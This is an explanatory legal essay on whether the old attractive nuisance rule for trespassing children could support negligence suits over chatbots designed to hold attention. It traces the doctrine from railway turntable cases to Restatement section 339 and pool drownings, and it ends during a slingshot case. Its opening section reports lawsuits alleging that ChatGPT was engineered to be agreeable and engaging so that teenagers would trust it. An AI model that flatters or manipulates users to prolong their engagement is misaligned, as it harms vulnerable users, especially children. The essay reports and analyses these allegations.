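# Attractive Nuisance and Chatbots Designed to Hold Attention: Could an Old Rule About Trespassing Children Ground Liability?

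## The legal question and the terms it uses

Attractive nuisance is a rule of American tort law about children who get hurt while trespassing on other people's land. Injured trespassers ordinarily have little claim against anyone. But under this rule, the land's "possessor" (whoever occupies and controls it, whether or not they own it) must take reasonable care to protect trespassing children if something that people built or put there endangers them and they are too young to judge the risk. Courts developed the rule in nineteenth-century cases about railway yards and later applied it to swimming pools.

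Suppose a child talks for months to a chatbot that a company designed to prolong conversation, and the child comes to harm. The child never entered anyone's land. Does the old rule, or the reasoning behind it, help the family sue the company?

An engagement-maximizing chatbot is a conversational AI product that its maker designed or tuned to increase how long or how often people use it. Heavy use alone does not make a chatbot engagement-maximizing, because people also spend hours with chatbots that they find useful. Whether a particular product fits the definition is usually disputed. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 argue that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users, including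 parental controls and reminders to take a break.

### Negligence and the duty of care

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a broken contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. Most accident suits allege the tort of negligence. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, an open textbook chapter, lists its four elements as duty, breach, causation and damages. The plaintiff (the person suing) must show that the defendant had a legal obligation to act reasonably, that the defendant failed to do so, that this failure caused the harm and was closely enough connected to it for a court to hold the defendant responsible, and that the plaintiff suffered a loss the law recognizes.

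The California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968) is one of the best-known American decisions on duty. Nancy Christian knew that the faucet handle in her bathroom was cracked and had told her landlord to replace it. James Rowland said that he was her guest, that he told her he was going to use the bathroom, and that she did not mention the crack. The handle broke in his hand and severed tendons and a nerve. Breach, causation and damage are easy to see in these facts. Duty was harder to establish, because under the rules of the time a host did not owe a social guest ordinary care over the condition of her home. The trial judge ruled for Christian without a trial.

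Those rules came from land law, which sorted people by their reason for being on the property. An invitee comes at the possessor's invitation for a business or public purpose, like a customer in a shop. A licensee has permission but no such purpose, like a dinner guest. A trespasser has no permission. The possessor owed ordinary care only to invitees. Licensees and trespassers could generally recover only if the possessor injured them willfully or wantonly.

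According to the California judges, a person's right to ordinary care came to depend on an invitation because the rules took shape in an England where landowners dominated public life, and they carried a heritage of feudalism. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the same explanation in *Kermarec v. Compagnie General Transatlantique* (1959), where it refused to extend the categories to visitors aboard ships. But lawyers have also defended the trespasser rule on practical grounds, and Christie gives two of them in *A Comment on Restatement Third of Torts' Proposed Treatment*. The first is that a possessor cannot sensibly guard against injury to people he has no reason to expect. The second is that he should be free to use his own land without the added burden of making it safe for intruders. A leading treatise that Christie cites rejects the first ground and rests the whole immunity on the second.

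If the immunity exists because owners do not expect trespassers, it does not help a company with millions of account holders, which can hardly say that it did not expect users. If the immunity exists to protect an owner's freedom, the company can at least argue for a comparable freedom to design its own product.

The California court abandoned the categories, reasoning that a man's "life or limb does not become less worthy of protection" because he came without permission. By 2011, on Christie's count, nearly half of American jurisdictions had stopped distinguishing licensees from invitees, but only about nine had also dropped the separate rule for trespassers. Henderson (2009), in *Trespassers on Land*, likewise found that only a minority of the states that had considered the question had adopted a single standard of reasonable care.

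The argument continues. In 2012 the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of common law rules, called Restatements, sided with the reformers. Its newest Restatement extends a duty of reasonable care to everyone except "flagrant" trespassers, as the Center for Justice & Democracy's *FAQ* explains. But a Restatement binds a court only once that court adopts it. The opponents' model statute, ALEC's *Trespasser Responsibility Act*, would preserve the older categories.

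Where those categories survive, attractive nuisance is a fairly modest exception for children. In *Bennett v. Stanley* (2001), a case about a five-year-old boy who drowned in a neighbor's disused pool, the Supreme Court of Ohio stressed that a landowner with an attractive nuisance owes only ordinary care and is not automatically liable for a child's injury. The exception gives a trespassing child roughly the same protection that a shop's customer already has.

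The attractive nuisance doctrine is an exception for trespassing children, which makes it awkward to apply to chatbots. A teenager with an account uses the service with the company's permission and as part of its business, so the teenager looks more like an invitee than a trespasser. If a court did treat the chatbot as a kind of premises, an ordinary user might not need the exception.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

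Negligence depends on the defendant's conduct, while strict product liability depends on the product. Under strict liability, a plaintiff who proves that a defect in the product caused the injury does not also have to prove that the maker was careless. Two kinds of defect come up in suits over software. A design defect is a danger that is present in every unit and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Failure to warn means not telling users about a risk the maker knew or should have known about.

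In practice, the line between strict liability and negligence is blurry, since a jury deciding whether a safer design was reasonable weighs much the same things as a jury deciding whether the designer took reasonable care. Strict liability is also not available everywhere. Christie notes that a North Carolina statute rules it out in product cases, and that Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan and Virginia never adopted it, relying largely on an implied promise of quality instead. Attractive nuisance is a form of negligence, so the family has to show that the possessor failed to take reasonable care, however dangerous the pool or the machine was.

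Public nuisance is a different claim from attractive nuisance, despite the similar name. Kendrick's *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* gives the usual definition, an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, and traces the claim to medieval England, where the Crown used it to clear obstructions from roads and waterways. Today, a state or local government typically sues a company on behalf of residents, as governments did over tobacco and opioids. In an attractive nuisance suit, a child or the child's family sues over that child's injury.

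Public nuisance claims have already reached technology companies. In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another* (2026), the state accuses Meta of creating a public nuisance of youth addiction to Instagram. (The subject of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) is further away: that suit is about allegedly deceptive safety claims and risky AI models, and not about how a chatbot holds a child's attention.)

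Critics think this is a misuse of an old tort. In *Public Nuisance & the First Amendment*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, Andrews (2026) argues that public nuisance claims are meant for local problems such as blocked highways. Andrews also argues that the way a platform arranges its users' posts is speech, which the Constitution protects. A company could raise a free-speech defense against an attractive nuisance claim too, because a chatbot's output consists largely of words.

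### What each stage of a lawsuit decides

A company facing such a suit usually begins with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then provide a remedy. The Massachusetts case had reached this stage in April 2026. The state alleges that Meta designed Instagram to induce compulsive use by children, meaning use that they find hard to stop even though it harms them. Meta relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that others supply. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that the statute did not bar the state's claims at that stage. It did not find that Instagram is addictive or that it had hurt anyone.

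If the suit survives, the two sides exchange evidence, and the defendant can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that there is no real dispute about the facts that matter. The plaintiffs in the faucet case and the Ohio pool case lost at this stage but won on appeal.

At trial the jury decides what happened and applies the law as the judge explains it. Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable over allegedly addictive features that caused a child mental distress. Another jury with similar evidence could decide the other way, and a court can overturn a verdict. Joseph Kermarec, the visitor in the ship case, fell on a stairway in 1948 and won a jury verdict. The trial judge set it aside because there was no proof that the shipowner actually knew of the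 defect, and a divided appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court ordered the verdict reinstated in 1959 because the shipowner had owed him reasonable care.

Appellate judges decide what the rule is, without hearing the witnesses again, and lower courts must follow it. Tort law is mostly state law, so a decision on attractive nuisance by Ohio's highest court governs Ohio and can only persuade judges elsewhere. An appeal can also change the law without settling who wins. When the Supreme Court of Ohio adopted the attractive nuisance rule in the pool case, it sent the dispute back for further proceedings and called it "by no means a guaranteed winner for the plaintiff".

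A settlement is a contract in which the defendant pays or promises something and the plaintiff drops the claim. It sets no precedent because no court decides whether the claim was valid. Kendrick describes how two opioid makers paid to settle claims based on a legal theory that the state's highest court later rejected. Oklahoma brought identical public nuisance claims against several opioid makers. Purdue Pharma settled for $270 million and Teva for $85 million. Johnson & Johnson went to trial and had a $465 million judgment entered against it, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court then held that the company could not be liable under the state's public nuisance law.

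The same caution applies to the settlement that states reached with Meta in August 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that many of the accusations in the eight new state suits echo the ones Meta settled, and Newsroom America reports that the states won $942 million from Meta. The settlement is good evidence of what Meta would pay to end the cases, but it does not oblige any judge to accept the same theories against OpenAI.

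### Two ways the rule could matter

A family could plead attractive nuisance as a claim in its own right. It would then have to meet all five conditions in the Restatement's version of the rule, which many states have adopted. Those conditions require a possessor of land and a trespassing child, so the court would have to treat a chatbot as a place or drop the land requirement.

Alternatively, the family could plead ordinary negligence and use attractive nuisance as an analogy. They would argue that courts have long expected care from people who keep something that foreseeably endangers children too young to judge the danger, and that a company with such a product should owe the same care. The family would not need to show that the harm involved land or trespass. But the rule would not bind the court, and the judge decides whether a duty exists and could find the comparison unconvincing.

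A California judge would consider the factors that the California Supreme Court listed in the faucet case. They include how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff was injured, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to the injury, and how much moral blame the conduct deserves. The others are the prevention of future harm, the burden that a duty would place on the defendant and the community, and the cost and availability of insurance. Attractive nuisance cases are most useful on foreseeability and burden, because judges in those cases have had to compare the danger to children with the trouble of removing it.

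The analogy may be unnecessary in some courts. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and the judges in the faucet case required a clear public policy reason for any exception. Decades before they adopted attractive nuisance, Ohio's judges held that children deserve care "proportioned to their inability to foresee and avoid the perils" they meet, and the Supreme Court of Ohio repeated that passage in the pool case. The analogy would therefore help most where a company says it owed the particular child no duty of care, perhaps because its terms of service barred children of that age. It would help much less with causation, because even if a duty were established, the family would have to prove that the chatbot's design contributed to the injury and that the child would not have come to the same harm without it.

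## From the railway turntable to the swimming pool: how the five-part test was built

A railway turntable is a rotating platform with track across it, which crews used to turn locomotives around. On March 29, 1869, six-year-old Henry Stout and two other boys, aged nine and ten, wandered over to the depot at Blair, Nebraska, a new settlement of a hundred or so people. One suggested playing on the turntable, a quarter of a mile away. Nobody was guarding it and it turned easily, so two of the boys began to push it around. As Henry tried to climb on, the moving rail crushed his foot against the end of the fixed track.

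The Sioux City & Pacific Railroad had not fenced the land. The heavy iron latch meant to hold the turntable in place was broken. An employee had seen boys playing there and forbidden it, but he was not in charge of the turntable and did not tell the people who were.

Henry's claim for $15,000 went to trial twice. At the first trial, *Stout v. Sioux City & P. R. Co.* in the Circuit Court, D. Nebraska (1872), railroad engineers testified that other companies did not lock or guard their turntables either. Judge Dundy told the jurors that a railroad was not liable if it did what prudent railroads generally did, and they could not agree on a verdict. At the second trial, in the same court, Judge Dillon told a new jury that the industry's practice was important evidence but was not conclusive. He also said that an adult could not have brought this claim and that he had "serious doubts" about whether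 a child could. The jury awarded Henry $7,500.

Judges kept disagreeing about whether evidence of industry practice was relevant. *Explaining the Fight over the Attractive Nuisance Doctrine* (1992), a history of the early cases, describes a Washington decision that excluded it, reasoning that leaving turntables unfastened was unreasonable no matter how many railroads did it. Minnesota's chief justice thought the evidence was relevant. Under either approach, a company cannot escape liability just by showing that its competitors are equally careless.

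The railroad took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court, which unanimously upheld the verdict in *Railroad Company v. Stout* in January 1874. Justice Ward Hunt spent little time on whether the railroad owed a trespassing boy any duty. He cited a few older decisions, including *Lynch v. Nurdin*, an English case about a child who climbed onto a cart, and concluded that a railroad owes strangers on its land less care than it owes its passengers but is still liable to strangers for its negligence.

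Most of the opinion is about whether the jury could reasonably find negligence. Hunt thought the jurors could infer from the injury itself that the turntable was dangerous. They could also infer that the railroad should have expected children, because its employees had seen boys playing there, and conclude that a lock or a repaired latch would have prevented the accident at little expense. He conceded that "the evidence is not strong and the negligence is slight", but he thought twelve people from different walks of life were better placed than a judge to decide what ordinary care required.

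Parts of this reasoning are weak. The fact that an accident happened doesn't show that a careful company would have predicted it. Hunt also counted the employee's knowledge against the company, although it had never reached anyone responsible for the turntable. But the reasoning matters a lot for later cases because it rests on what the railroad should have foreseen and how cheaply it could have acted, not on the turntable having lured Henry onto the land. The railroad won for the same kind of reason in the Illinois Supreme Court's *St. Louis, Vandalia & Terre Haute R. R. v. Bell* (1876), where a nine-year-old had suffered a similar injury. The turntable had a latch and stood in an isolated place, so the judges did not think the company was negligent.

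### Temptation as a kind of invitation

The idea of attraction came from Minnesota, where the state Supreme Court decided *Keffe v. Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway*, another turntable case, in January 1875. It reversed a trial judge who had ordered a verdict for the railroad. *Twist v. Winona & St. Peter Railroad Company*, a later case from the same court, summarized the argument. Some dangerous machinery strongly tempts young children, so an owner who leaves it in the open, with reason to believe that they will play on it and get hurt, must take reasonable care to protect them.

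This argument was useful because, under the old visitor categories, possessors already owed care to people they had invited. If leaving out an irresistible plaything amounted to inviting a child, a judge could protect the child without conceding that trespassers in general had any right to care. But the invitation was a fiction, since no railroad wanted children on its turntables. *Explaining the Fight over the Attractive Nuisance Doctrine* notes that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller later used attractive nuisance as an example of a doctrine that is "plainly fictitious".

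Lawyers often credit *Keffe* with the name "attractive nuisance" as well as the idea. The case may not have introduced the name, but the name was established by 1901, when a Michigan judge called it a "generic term". Justice Young, who wrote the *Keffe* opinion, was not hostile to the railroads. He left the court the day the decision came out, and by 1877 he was chief counsel to the railroad entrepreneur James J. Hill.

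Once attraction became part of the rule, judges had to decide what children find attractive. A Texas court described a seven-year-old girl in a cotton oil mill as "charmed with the novel and alluring scenes" around her. An Iowa court found that a corn-husking machine was not inherently attractive, and a Texas court said the same of a conveyor belt at a cotton gin. Some states confined the rule to turntables, and others, including Ohio in 1907, rejected it entirely.

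### The poisoned cellar and the allurement requirement

The most restrictive version of the rule came from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United Zinc & Chemical Company v. Britt* (1922). The company had once made sulfuric acid and zinc on about twenty acres at the edge of Iola, Kansas. It tore its building down in 1910 but left an open cellar, which filled with water. The water looked clear, but the company knew it contained sulfuric acid and zinc sulfate. In July 1916 two brothers, aged eight and eleven, whose family was camping some distance away, went into the water and died of poisoning.

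Their parents won a jury verdict and kept it on the first appeal, but the Supreme Court reversed. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that children have no more right than adults to enter other people's land, and that a landowner does not have to expect them merely because they are children. He said that temptation is not invitation, but allowed that it might have the same legal effect where an owner knowingly exposes something certain to attract children so young that they "follow a bait as mechanically as a fish". He wanted judges to apply that principle very cautiously.

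The parents could not satisfy the allurement requirement, which is that the dangerous thing itself must have drawn the child onto the land. Holmes doubted that the boys could have seen the water from anywhere they were entitled to be, and he found no evidence that it had drawn them onto the land. The parents also had not shown that children regularly went there, which might have supported an implied permission.

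This requirement produces odd results. Suppose one child sees the pool from the road and walks over to swim, while another comes in chasing a dog and then finds the pool. The water is equally poisonous to both, the company knows the same facts, and the same fence would save both, but only the child who saw the pool from the road has a claim. The requirement makes sense if the duty comes from a fictional invitation, because an invitation has to reach the guest before the visit, but it makes much less sense if the duty comes from the foreseeability of harm, as it did in the Nebraska case.

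Justice John Clarke dissented, joined by Chief Justice Taft and Justice Day. He described a photograph in which the cellar looked like an inviting brick-sided swimming pool, and pointed out that the land had no fence or warning sign and lay beside a city of about 10,000 people. Some of the men who pulled the boys out became seriously ill from the water. Clarke thought that reasonable people could disagree about whether the company should have anticipated children, so the jury should decide. He accused the majority of replacing a humane doctrine with a harsh one and of overruling two leading decisions, the Nebraska turntable case and an 1894 case about a boy who fell into burning coal waste.

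Summaries of *Britt* that describe it as overturned, as some do, overstate what happened. The U.S. Supreme Court followed it later in 1922, ruling against an eight-year-old who had climbed to the top girder of a bridge after checking that no policeman was around. In *Best v. District of Columbia* (1934), where a child had died after falling through a hole in a wharf, the Court held that the owner had a duty to take reasonable precautions. *Best* clearly shifted the emphasis toward negligence, and a later court quoted it in *Hankins v. Southern Foundation* for the proposition that "the question is one of negligence". But the children in *Best* could see the sand piles on the wharf from the street and regularly played there, so the family arguably had a good claim even under Holmes's reasoning in *Britt*, and the justices had no need to overrule it.

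*Britt* mostly lost its force in other ways. In 1938 the Supreme Court held in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* that federal judges must apply state law in ordinary accident suits between citizens of different states, so *Britt* no longer controlled the cases for which Holmes had written it. Meanwhile, state courts were adopting a rule without any allurement requirement, although a survey in the Utah Supreme Court's *Kessler v. Mortenson* (2000) lists Florida and Tennessee as still requiring that something enticed the child.

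### Section 339 and the pool in Ohio

The rule that displaced *Britt* is section 339 of the Restatement. The American Law Institute published the first version in 1934 and a revised one in 1965. It covers physical harm to trespassing children from an artificial condition on land, and the child has to establish all five of these conditions:

- (a) The possessor knows, or has reason to know, that children are likely to trespass at the place where the condition is.
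- (b) The possessor knows or has reason to know about the condition, and realizes or should realize that it exposes those children to an unreasonable risk of death or serious bodily harm.
- (c) Because of their youth, the children do not notice the condition, or do not understand the risk of meddling with it or going near it.
- (d) Keeping the condition is of little use to the possessor, and removing the danger would be a small burden, compared with the risk to the children.
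- (e) The possessor does not take reasonable care to remove the danger or to protect the children in some other way.

None of the five parts requires attraction, which was once a condition of liability. An enticing object can still be evidence for the plaintiff, because it makes trespassing more foreseeable and may distract a child from the danger. The 1934 version had four parts. The revision added to (d) the burden of removing the danger and made reasonable care a separate requirement in (e). If these changes favor either side, they favor possessors.

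*Bennett v. Stanley*, the Ohio pool case, shows how the five parts of the test work together. In June 1996, the Stanleys bought a house with a swimming pool that had gone unused for three years. They drained it once, then let more than six feet of rainwater collect in it. They removed the tarp and the fencing on two sides. The pool had no ladders, its walls were slimy with algae, and frogs and tadpoles lived in it. That fall, the Bennetts moved in next door with three young children. In March 1997, five-year-old Chance went to the pool, apparently to look at the frogs, and fell in. His mother, Cher, apparently drowned trying to save him.

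When the Supreme Court of Ohio adopted section 339, it discussed in some detail whether the children's presence was foreseeable, but it left a jury to apply the test. The evidence bears differently on each of the test's five parts.

On (a), the Stanleys knew that young children lived about a hundred feet away and had seen them outside unsupervised. The fencing between the two properties had an eight-foot gap, and Stacey Stanley had once called Chance over to fetch a dog. Rickey Bennett had never seen the children playing near the pool, but the Ohio judges thought a jury could still find a visit foreseeable. They contrasted an earlier case in which a toddler visiting her grandparents wandered into a neighbor's pool and died. Those neighbors had no reason to expect her.

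A plaintiff does not have to show that children had trespassed before. In *Crawford v. Pacific Western Mobile Estates, Inc.* (Missouri Court of Appeals, 1977), six-year-old Mark Crawford drowned in a sewage tank at the trailer park where he lived. There was no evidence that any child had ever been inside the six-foot fence around the tank. But maintenance workers had piled concrete blocks against the fence like a staircase, children played on the blocks, and the manager walked past them about three times a day. The court held that the company had ample reason to expect that a child would eventually climb over.

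Part (b) combines knowledge of the condition with a judgment about its danger. The Stanleys knew about their pool and testified that they never worried about the children getting into it, but that would not protect them from liability if a reasonable owner would have worried. In Missouri, the fence and locked gate counted against the trailer park because they showed that the company understood the danger. This gives possessors a reason not to take precautions, though probably a weaker one than it seems, because the same precautions help to prove reasonable care under (e).

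On (c), a jury would have to decide whether Chance, who was five, understood the danger of slippery walls and deep water with no way out. His stepfather, Rickey Bennett, had told the children to stay away from the pool. The Stanleys could argue that Chance therefore knew of the danger, and the Bennetts could answer that a child can know something is forbidden without understanding why.

The family seems to win the comparison in (d) easily. The disused pool, full of rainwater, was of little use to anyone, and the Stanleys could have drained it again or put the fencing back. But the Ohio judges noted that the rule does not cover a condition essential to the landowner. They quoted a Restatement comment that makes a possessor liable only for a grave risk he could remove without seriously interfering with his legitimate use of the land. A busy public pool would be a harder case than an abandoned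 one of the same depth.

Part (e) concerns what the possessor did. The Stanleys put up no signs and had removed existing protection. But the Missouri Court of Appeals, drawing on another Restatement comment, explained that a possessor who has taken all reasonable care is not liable even if a child still gets hurt, and that sometimes a warning is all that reasonable care requires. The trailer park had given no warning, and moving the blocks would have cost almost nothing. The court restored the Crawfords' $30,000 verdict.

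Cher Bennett's claim raised a separate problem because she was an adult. The lower court had treated her as a licensee, to whom the Stanleys owed only the duty they owed a trespasser. The Supreme Court of Ohio held that if she entered to rescue her son from an attractive nuisance, the Stanleys owed her ordinary care as well. Three of the seven justices did not join this part. Justice Cook, writing for two of them, saw no need to extend the children's rule to adults, because Ohio's ordinary rescue doctrine already let a rescuer recover from whoever negligently put the other person in danger. The two approaches seem to differ little in practice, since both depend on negligence toward the child and neither covers adults who get into trouble on their own.

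Cook also complained that the majority had adopted attractive nuisance even though the Bennetts never asked for it. Their lawyers had repeatedly told the courts that their clients did not need the doctrine to win.

### Physical harm, obvious dangers and teenagers

Section 339 covers only physical harm, which in its ordinary sense does not include distress alone or months lost to compulsive use of something. A child who is physically injured must also show that the possessor should have recognized beforehand a risk of death or serious bodily harm. The rule's wording therefore fits a death or a bodily injury much better than it fits most complaints about lost sleep or loneliness.

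Possessors also do not have to protect children from dangers that children understand. A Restatement comment, which the Missouri Court of Appeals quoted, lists fire, water and falling from a height as dangers that any child old enough to go around alone can normally be expected to understand. The comment makes an exception where something hides the danger or distracts the child from it. In the Restatement's illustrations, a landowner is not liable when a trespassing child drowns in an ordinary artificial pond, but is liable when a young child from the nursery next door drowns in one stocked with goldfish.

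The exception decided the Crawford case. Mark knew how to swim, and the company argued that any child understands the danger of water. The judges noted that the murky water hid its depth, that a ball was floating on the surface, and that makeshift bridges led out over the tank. A boy focused on the ball might not notice that the walls were sheer and had no ladder. The judges relied on an earlier case in which a boy climbed a silo to look for a pigeon roost 72 feet up. A jury could find that the pigeons had distracted him from the height. The frogs in the Stanleys' pool would support the same argument for Chance.

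Attraction therefore still matters under the modern rule, section 339, because it can explain why a child failed to appreciate the danger after entering the land. Under *Britt*, the question was whether the danger brought the child there. The modern version would be much more useful to a family suing over a product designed to hold attention, though a court would still have to accept that the product and the danger are comparable to a ball and a tank.

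California judges looked more closely at whether the particular child could understand an obvious danger. In the Supreme Court of California's *King v. Lennen* (1959), a boy of eighteen months drowned in a neighbor's dirty, opaque pool. The neighbors' teenage daughter, who babysat him, had often taken him there to play with the family's animals. Older California decisions had treated water as a common danger that could never make a possessor liable. The majority disapproved those decisions, reasoning that it does not matter how common a danger is if the child is too young to understand it.

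Justice Spence dissented. He had argued in earlier cases that landowners should not have to make their property safe for children too young to be out alone, and that a fixed rule about common dangers at least let people know their legal position. The majority answered that parents cannot watch even very young children all the time. A fixed list of obvious dangers makes the law predictable, but it denies a claim to the children least able to protect themselves.

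The same focus on the individual child works against older plaintiffs. In *Garcia v. Soogian* (1959), Dolores Garcia, aged twelve years and eight months, was playing a kind of hide-and-seek on a building lot at dusk. She tried to jump over a stack of prefabricated panels, landed on top and put her foot through a window. The trial judge ruled for her, but the Supreme Court of California reversed. It saw no evidence that she was less intelligent than other children her age, and it thought a normal child over twelve would appreciate the danger of jumping over a large pile she could not see properly.

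Dolores may well not have seen the glass, but her claim failed because the darkness, not her immaturity, explained the mistake. The words "because of their youth" in part (c) therefore matter a great deal for teenagers. A fifteen-year-old's misjudgment of a danger does not meet that requirement if an adult in the same position would have made the same mistake. The plaintiff needs evidence that people of that age are worse at recognizing this particular risk.

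Section 339 has no fixed age limit. The 1934 text protected "young children", and the 1965 revision dropped the word "young". Even so, many of the winning plaintiffs are small children. According to *Explaining the Fight over the Attractive Nuisance Doctrine*, courts in the early cases typically regarded children over ten as old enough to understand the risks. One exception was twelve-year-old Jerry Fitzsimmons, who lost a leg on a Kansas turntable in 1873. The Kansas Supreme Court eventually upheld a jury award. His father had warned him about trains but not about the turntable, whose danger was not obvious. An older child has a better chance of winning when the hazard is unfamiliar than when it is a pool or a pile of glass.

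### How states differ

By 1980 some 35 states had adopted section 339, but a plaintiff's position still depends on where the accident happened. Utah was late to adopt it. In the Utah Supreme Court case, six-year-old Eric Kessler was playing hide-and-seek in a half-built house when he backed into a hole for the staircase and fell through. Two older decisions barred all attractive nuisance claims over residential construction sites. The state's general rule, dating from 1908, also required that the danger be uncommon and "attractive and alluring" to children, and the hole could hardly have attracted Eric, since he backed into it without looking.

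The Utah judges overruled the two older decisions and replaced the 1908 rule with section 339. The builders argued that they would have to fence their sites and pay more for insurance, and that home buyers would bear the cost. The judges replied that the burden was temporary and that the builder could best deal with hazards that changed from day to day. Eric still had to prove his case, since a house under construction is not automatically an attractive nuisance.

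Utah kept a complete exemption for irrigation canals because many people's livelihoods depended on irrigation, fencing miles of canal would cost too much, and local governments could impose safety rules themselves. An industry that can make similar arguments about its value and the cost of protection might hope for similar treatment. But the Utah judges refused to exempt homebuilders, even though people also need houses.

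In *Britt*, Justice Clarke named the Massachusetts courts as the leaders of the "hard doctrine". The state legislature later changed course by enacting *Section 85Q*, which repeats the five parts almost word for word. It applies to a person who maintains an artificial condition "upon his own land" and covers only physical harm to trespassing children. Judges have less freedom to extend a statute beyond land than to extend a rule that judges made. A Massachusetts family whose child was not hurt on someone else's land would probably do better to argue ordinary negligence and cite the statute as an analogy.

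California went furthest. Its Supreme Court had adopted section 339 by 1958, when it considered a $50,000 verdict for a boy who suffered brain damage in a pool accident. Section 339 is an exception to the immunity that possessors of land had against trespassers' claims. Ten years later, the court abolished that immunity in *Rowland v. Christian*, the faucet case, which made the exception largely unnecessary. A visitor's status can still affect what care was reasonable, but it no longer decides whether the possessor owed any. Callahan Law, a California law firm, dates the formal end of the separate doctrine to a 1970 appeals court decision, *Beard v. Atchison, Topeka & Santa Fe Railway*.

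The older California cases remain useful examples of how to reason about children. A jury deciding whether a pool owner took reasonable care will still consider whether the owner should have expected toddlers, whether they could understand the danger, and what a fence would have cost. But a plaintiff no longer has to prove each of these as a separate element, and may still win if the evidence on one is weak.

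In 2000, the Utah Supreme Court counted eight jurisdictions, including California and New York, that had no attractive nuisance doctrine because they had abolished the visitor categories without keeping an exception for trespassers (Illinois had abolished them only for children). Thirteen others had kept their own versions of the doctrine. Seven more had adopted neither section 339 nor their own version, though one of them, Ohio, adopted the doctrine the following year.

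Section 51 of the Restatement (Third) follows the California approach. It imposes a general duty of reasonable care whether the risk comes from the possessor's conduct, an artificial condition or a natural one. A five-year-old who wants to look at frogs is very unlikely to count as one of the "flagrant" trespassers whom section 52 treats separately. In a state that adopts section 51, such a child is owed a duty without a special test, although the child's age still affects what counts as reasonable care. Section 51 applies only to possessors of land, so someone hurt by a product or service must find a duty of care elsewhere in negligence law.

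## Slingshots and lighters: children hurt by products rather than land

Section 339 binds only possessors of land, but one of the precedents behind the doctrine did not involve a danger on the defendant's land. In *Lynch v Nurdin* (1841), which the U.S. Supreme Court cited in the Nebraska turntable case, a driver left his employer's horse and cart in an English street where children were playing. One child climbed on the wheel and was hurt when other children disturbed the horse. The appeal judges held that the trial judge was right to let a jury decide whether the driver was negligent, and that the employer was liable if the driver was.

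Aderman's *The Attractive Nuisance Doctrine with Emphasis upon Its Application in Wisconsin* traces the doctrine to this case and describes the child as a seven-year-old who was trespassing on the cart. He was not on anyone's private land. Lord Denman, the chief justice, thought it negligent to leave a dangerous thing where it was extremely probable that "some other person will unjustifiably set it in motion" and injure a third, as quoted in *Cooke v Midland Great Western Railway Company of Ireland*. That describes the later slingshot and lighter cases fairly well, since in most of them one child used the product and another was hurt.

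### Defendants who do not possess the land

The most useful American decision on this point came from Illinois in 1955. In July 1948, a lumber company delivered seven or eight tons of boards to a Chicago lot where a contractor was building a house. The driver rolled the load off his truck, removed the chains and left the pile unbraced, close to where two alleys met. The next day, eleven-year-old Lee Roy Kahn climbed the pile because it looked like a boat. He was tying a string to a branch to make a bell when the planks gave way. A jury awarded him $20,000 against both companies, but an intermediate appeals court ruled for the companies, partly because the lumber company did not possess or control the lot.

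The state's highest court disagreed. The contractor controlled the site, so the usual exception for children applied to it. The lumber company couldn't rely on the trespasser rule at all, because Lee Roy had not trespassed against the lumber company. It owed him ordinary care, and a jury could find that it should have expected children to climb a pile of lumber beside two alleys during the summer vacation. Like section 339, their decision did not require attraction. (They sent the case back for the lower court to deal with the companies' other arguments.)

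This reasoning seems right, since a child suing someone who lacks a landowner's immunity doesn't need an exception to it. Pennsylvania judges had already said in 1936 that only the owner of the premises can use the defense against trespassers.

The New Mexico Supreme Court (1962) took a similar view of the law, though the family lost. Two children, aged eight and seven, climbed into an unlocked airplane at an unattended airport and could not get out. The boy died in the heat and his sister needed hospital treatment. The judges saw no real difference between attractive nuisance and ordinary negligence, apart from an allowance for how small children behave. They therefore dropped the requirement that the defendant possess the land and applied the other conditions. The pilot had landed there about a hundred times without seeing a child, so he had no reason to expect one.

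Some courts have ruled the other way. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Chadwick v. Detroit & Toledo Shore Line Railroad* (1961), a six-year-old lost both legs trying to hop a ride on a train. The suit alleged that a pond formed by the railroads' rights-of-way had drawn children to the area. One of the four defendants owned neither the pond, the track nor the train, and the court dismissed the claim against it because section 339 applies to "a possessor of land". The case is weak authority for product makers because that defendant had supplied nothing that hurt the boy and would probably have won under ordinary negligence too.

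*Cogswell v. Warren Brothers Road Co* (1967), decided by the Supreme Judicial Court of Maine, is a bigger problem for plaintiffs. A road company left a flatbed trailer on a street in Portland, in a neighborhood with about 22 children aged ten or under. The trailer tipped on its single axle like a seesaw, and children ran back and forth on it until one end came down across the legs of a five-year-old girl. Maine had never accepted attractive nuisance, and the court extended the trespasser rule from land to movable property in public places. The company therefore owed a child who climbed on the trailer only a duty to avoid willful, wanton or reckless conduct. The girl lost because the evidence did not show whether she had been joining in or just standing nearby.

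Justice Dufresne, dissenting, accepted Maine's rule for land but not for a street that children had an equal right to use. He rewrote the Restatement's conditions to cover the owner of a dangerous object on the highway and cited decisions from nine other states to show that most courts would let the girl recover.

*Cogswell* shows a danger in comparing things to land. A court that accepts the comparison might give the owner of the thing a landowner's immunity without the exception for children. Still, the Maine rule applies only to children who use the thing without permission, so it doesn't cover a child who buys a product and uses it as the seller expects.

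### Marketing slingshots to children

In August 1967, eleven-year-old Joseph Alfono bought two slingshots for ten cents each at a discount store and gave one to his friend Royal Moning, who was twelve. They rode their bicycles to a park and shot at frogs. A pellet from Joseph's slingshot hit Royal in the eye and blinded him in that eye. Royal settled with the Alfonos and pursued claims against the manufacturer, the wholesaler and the store.

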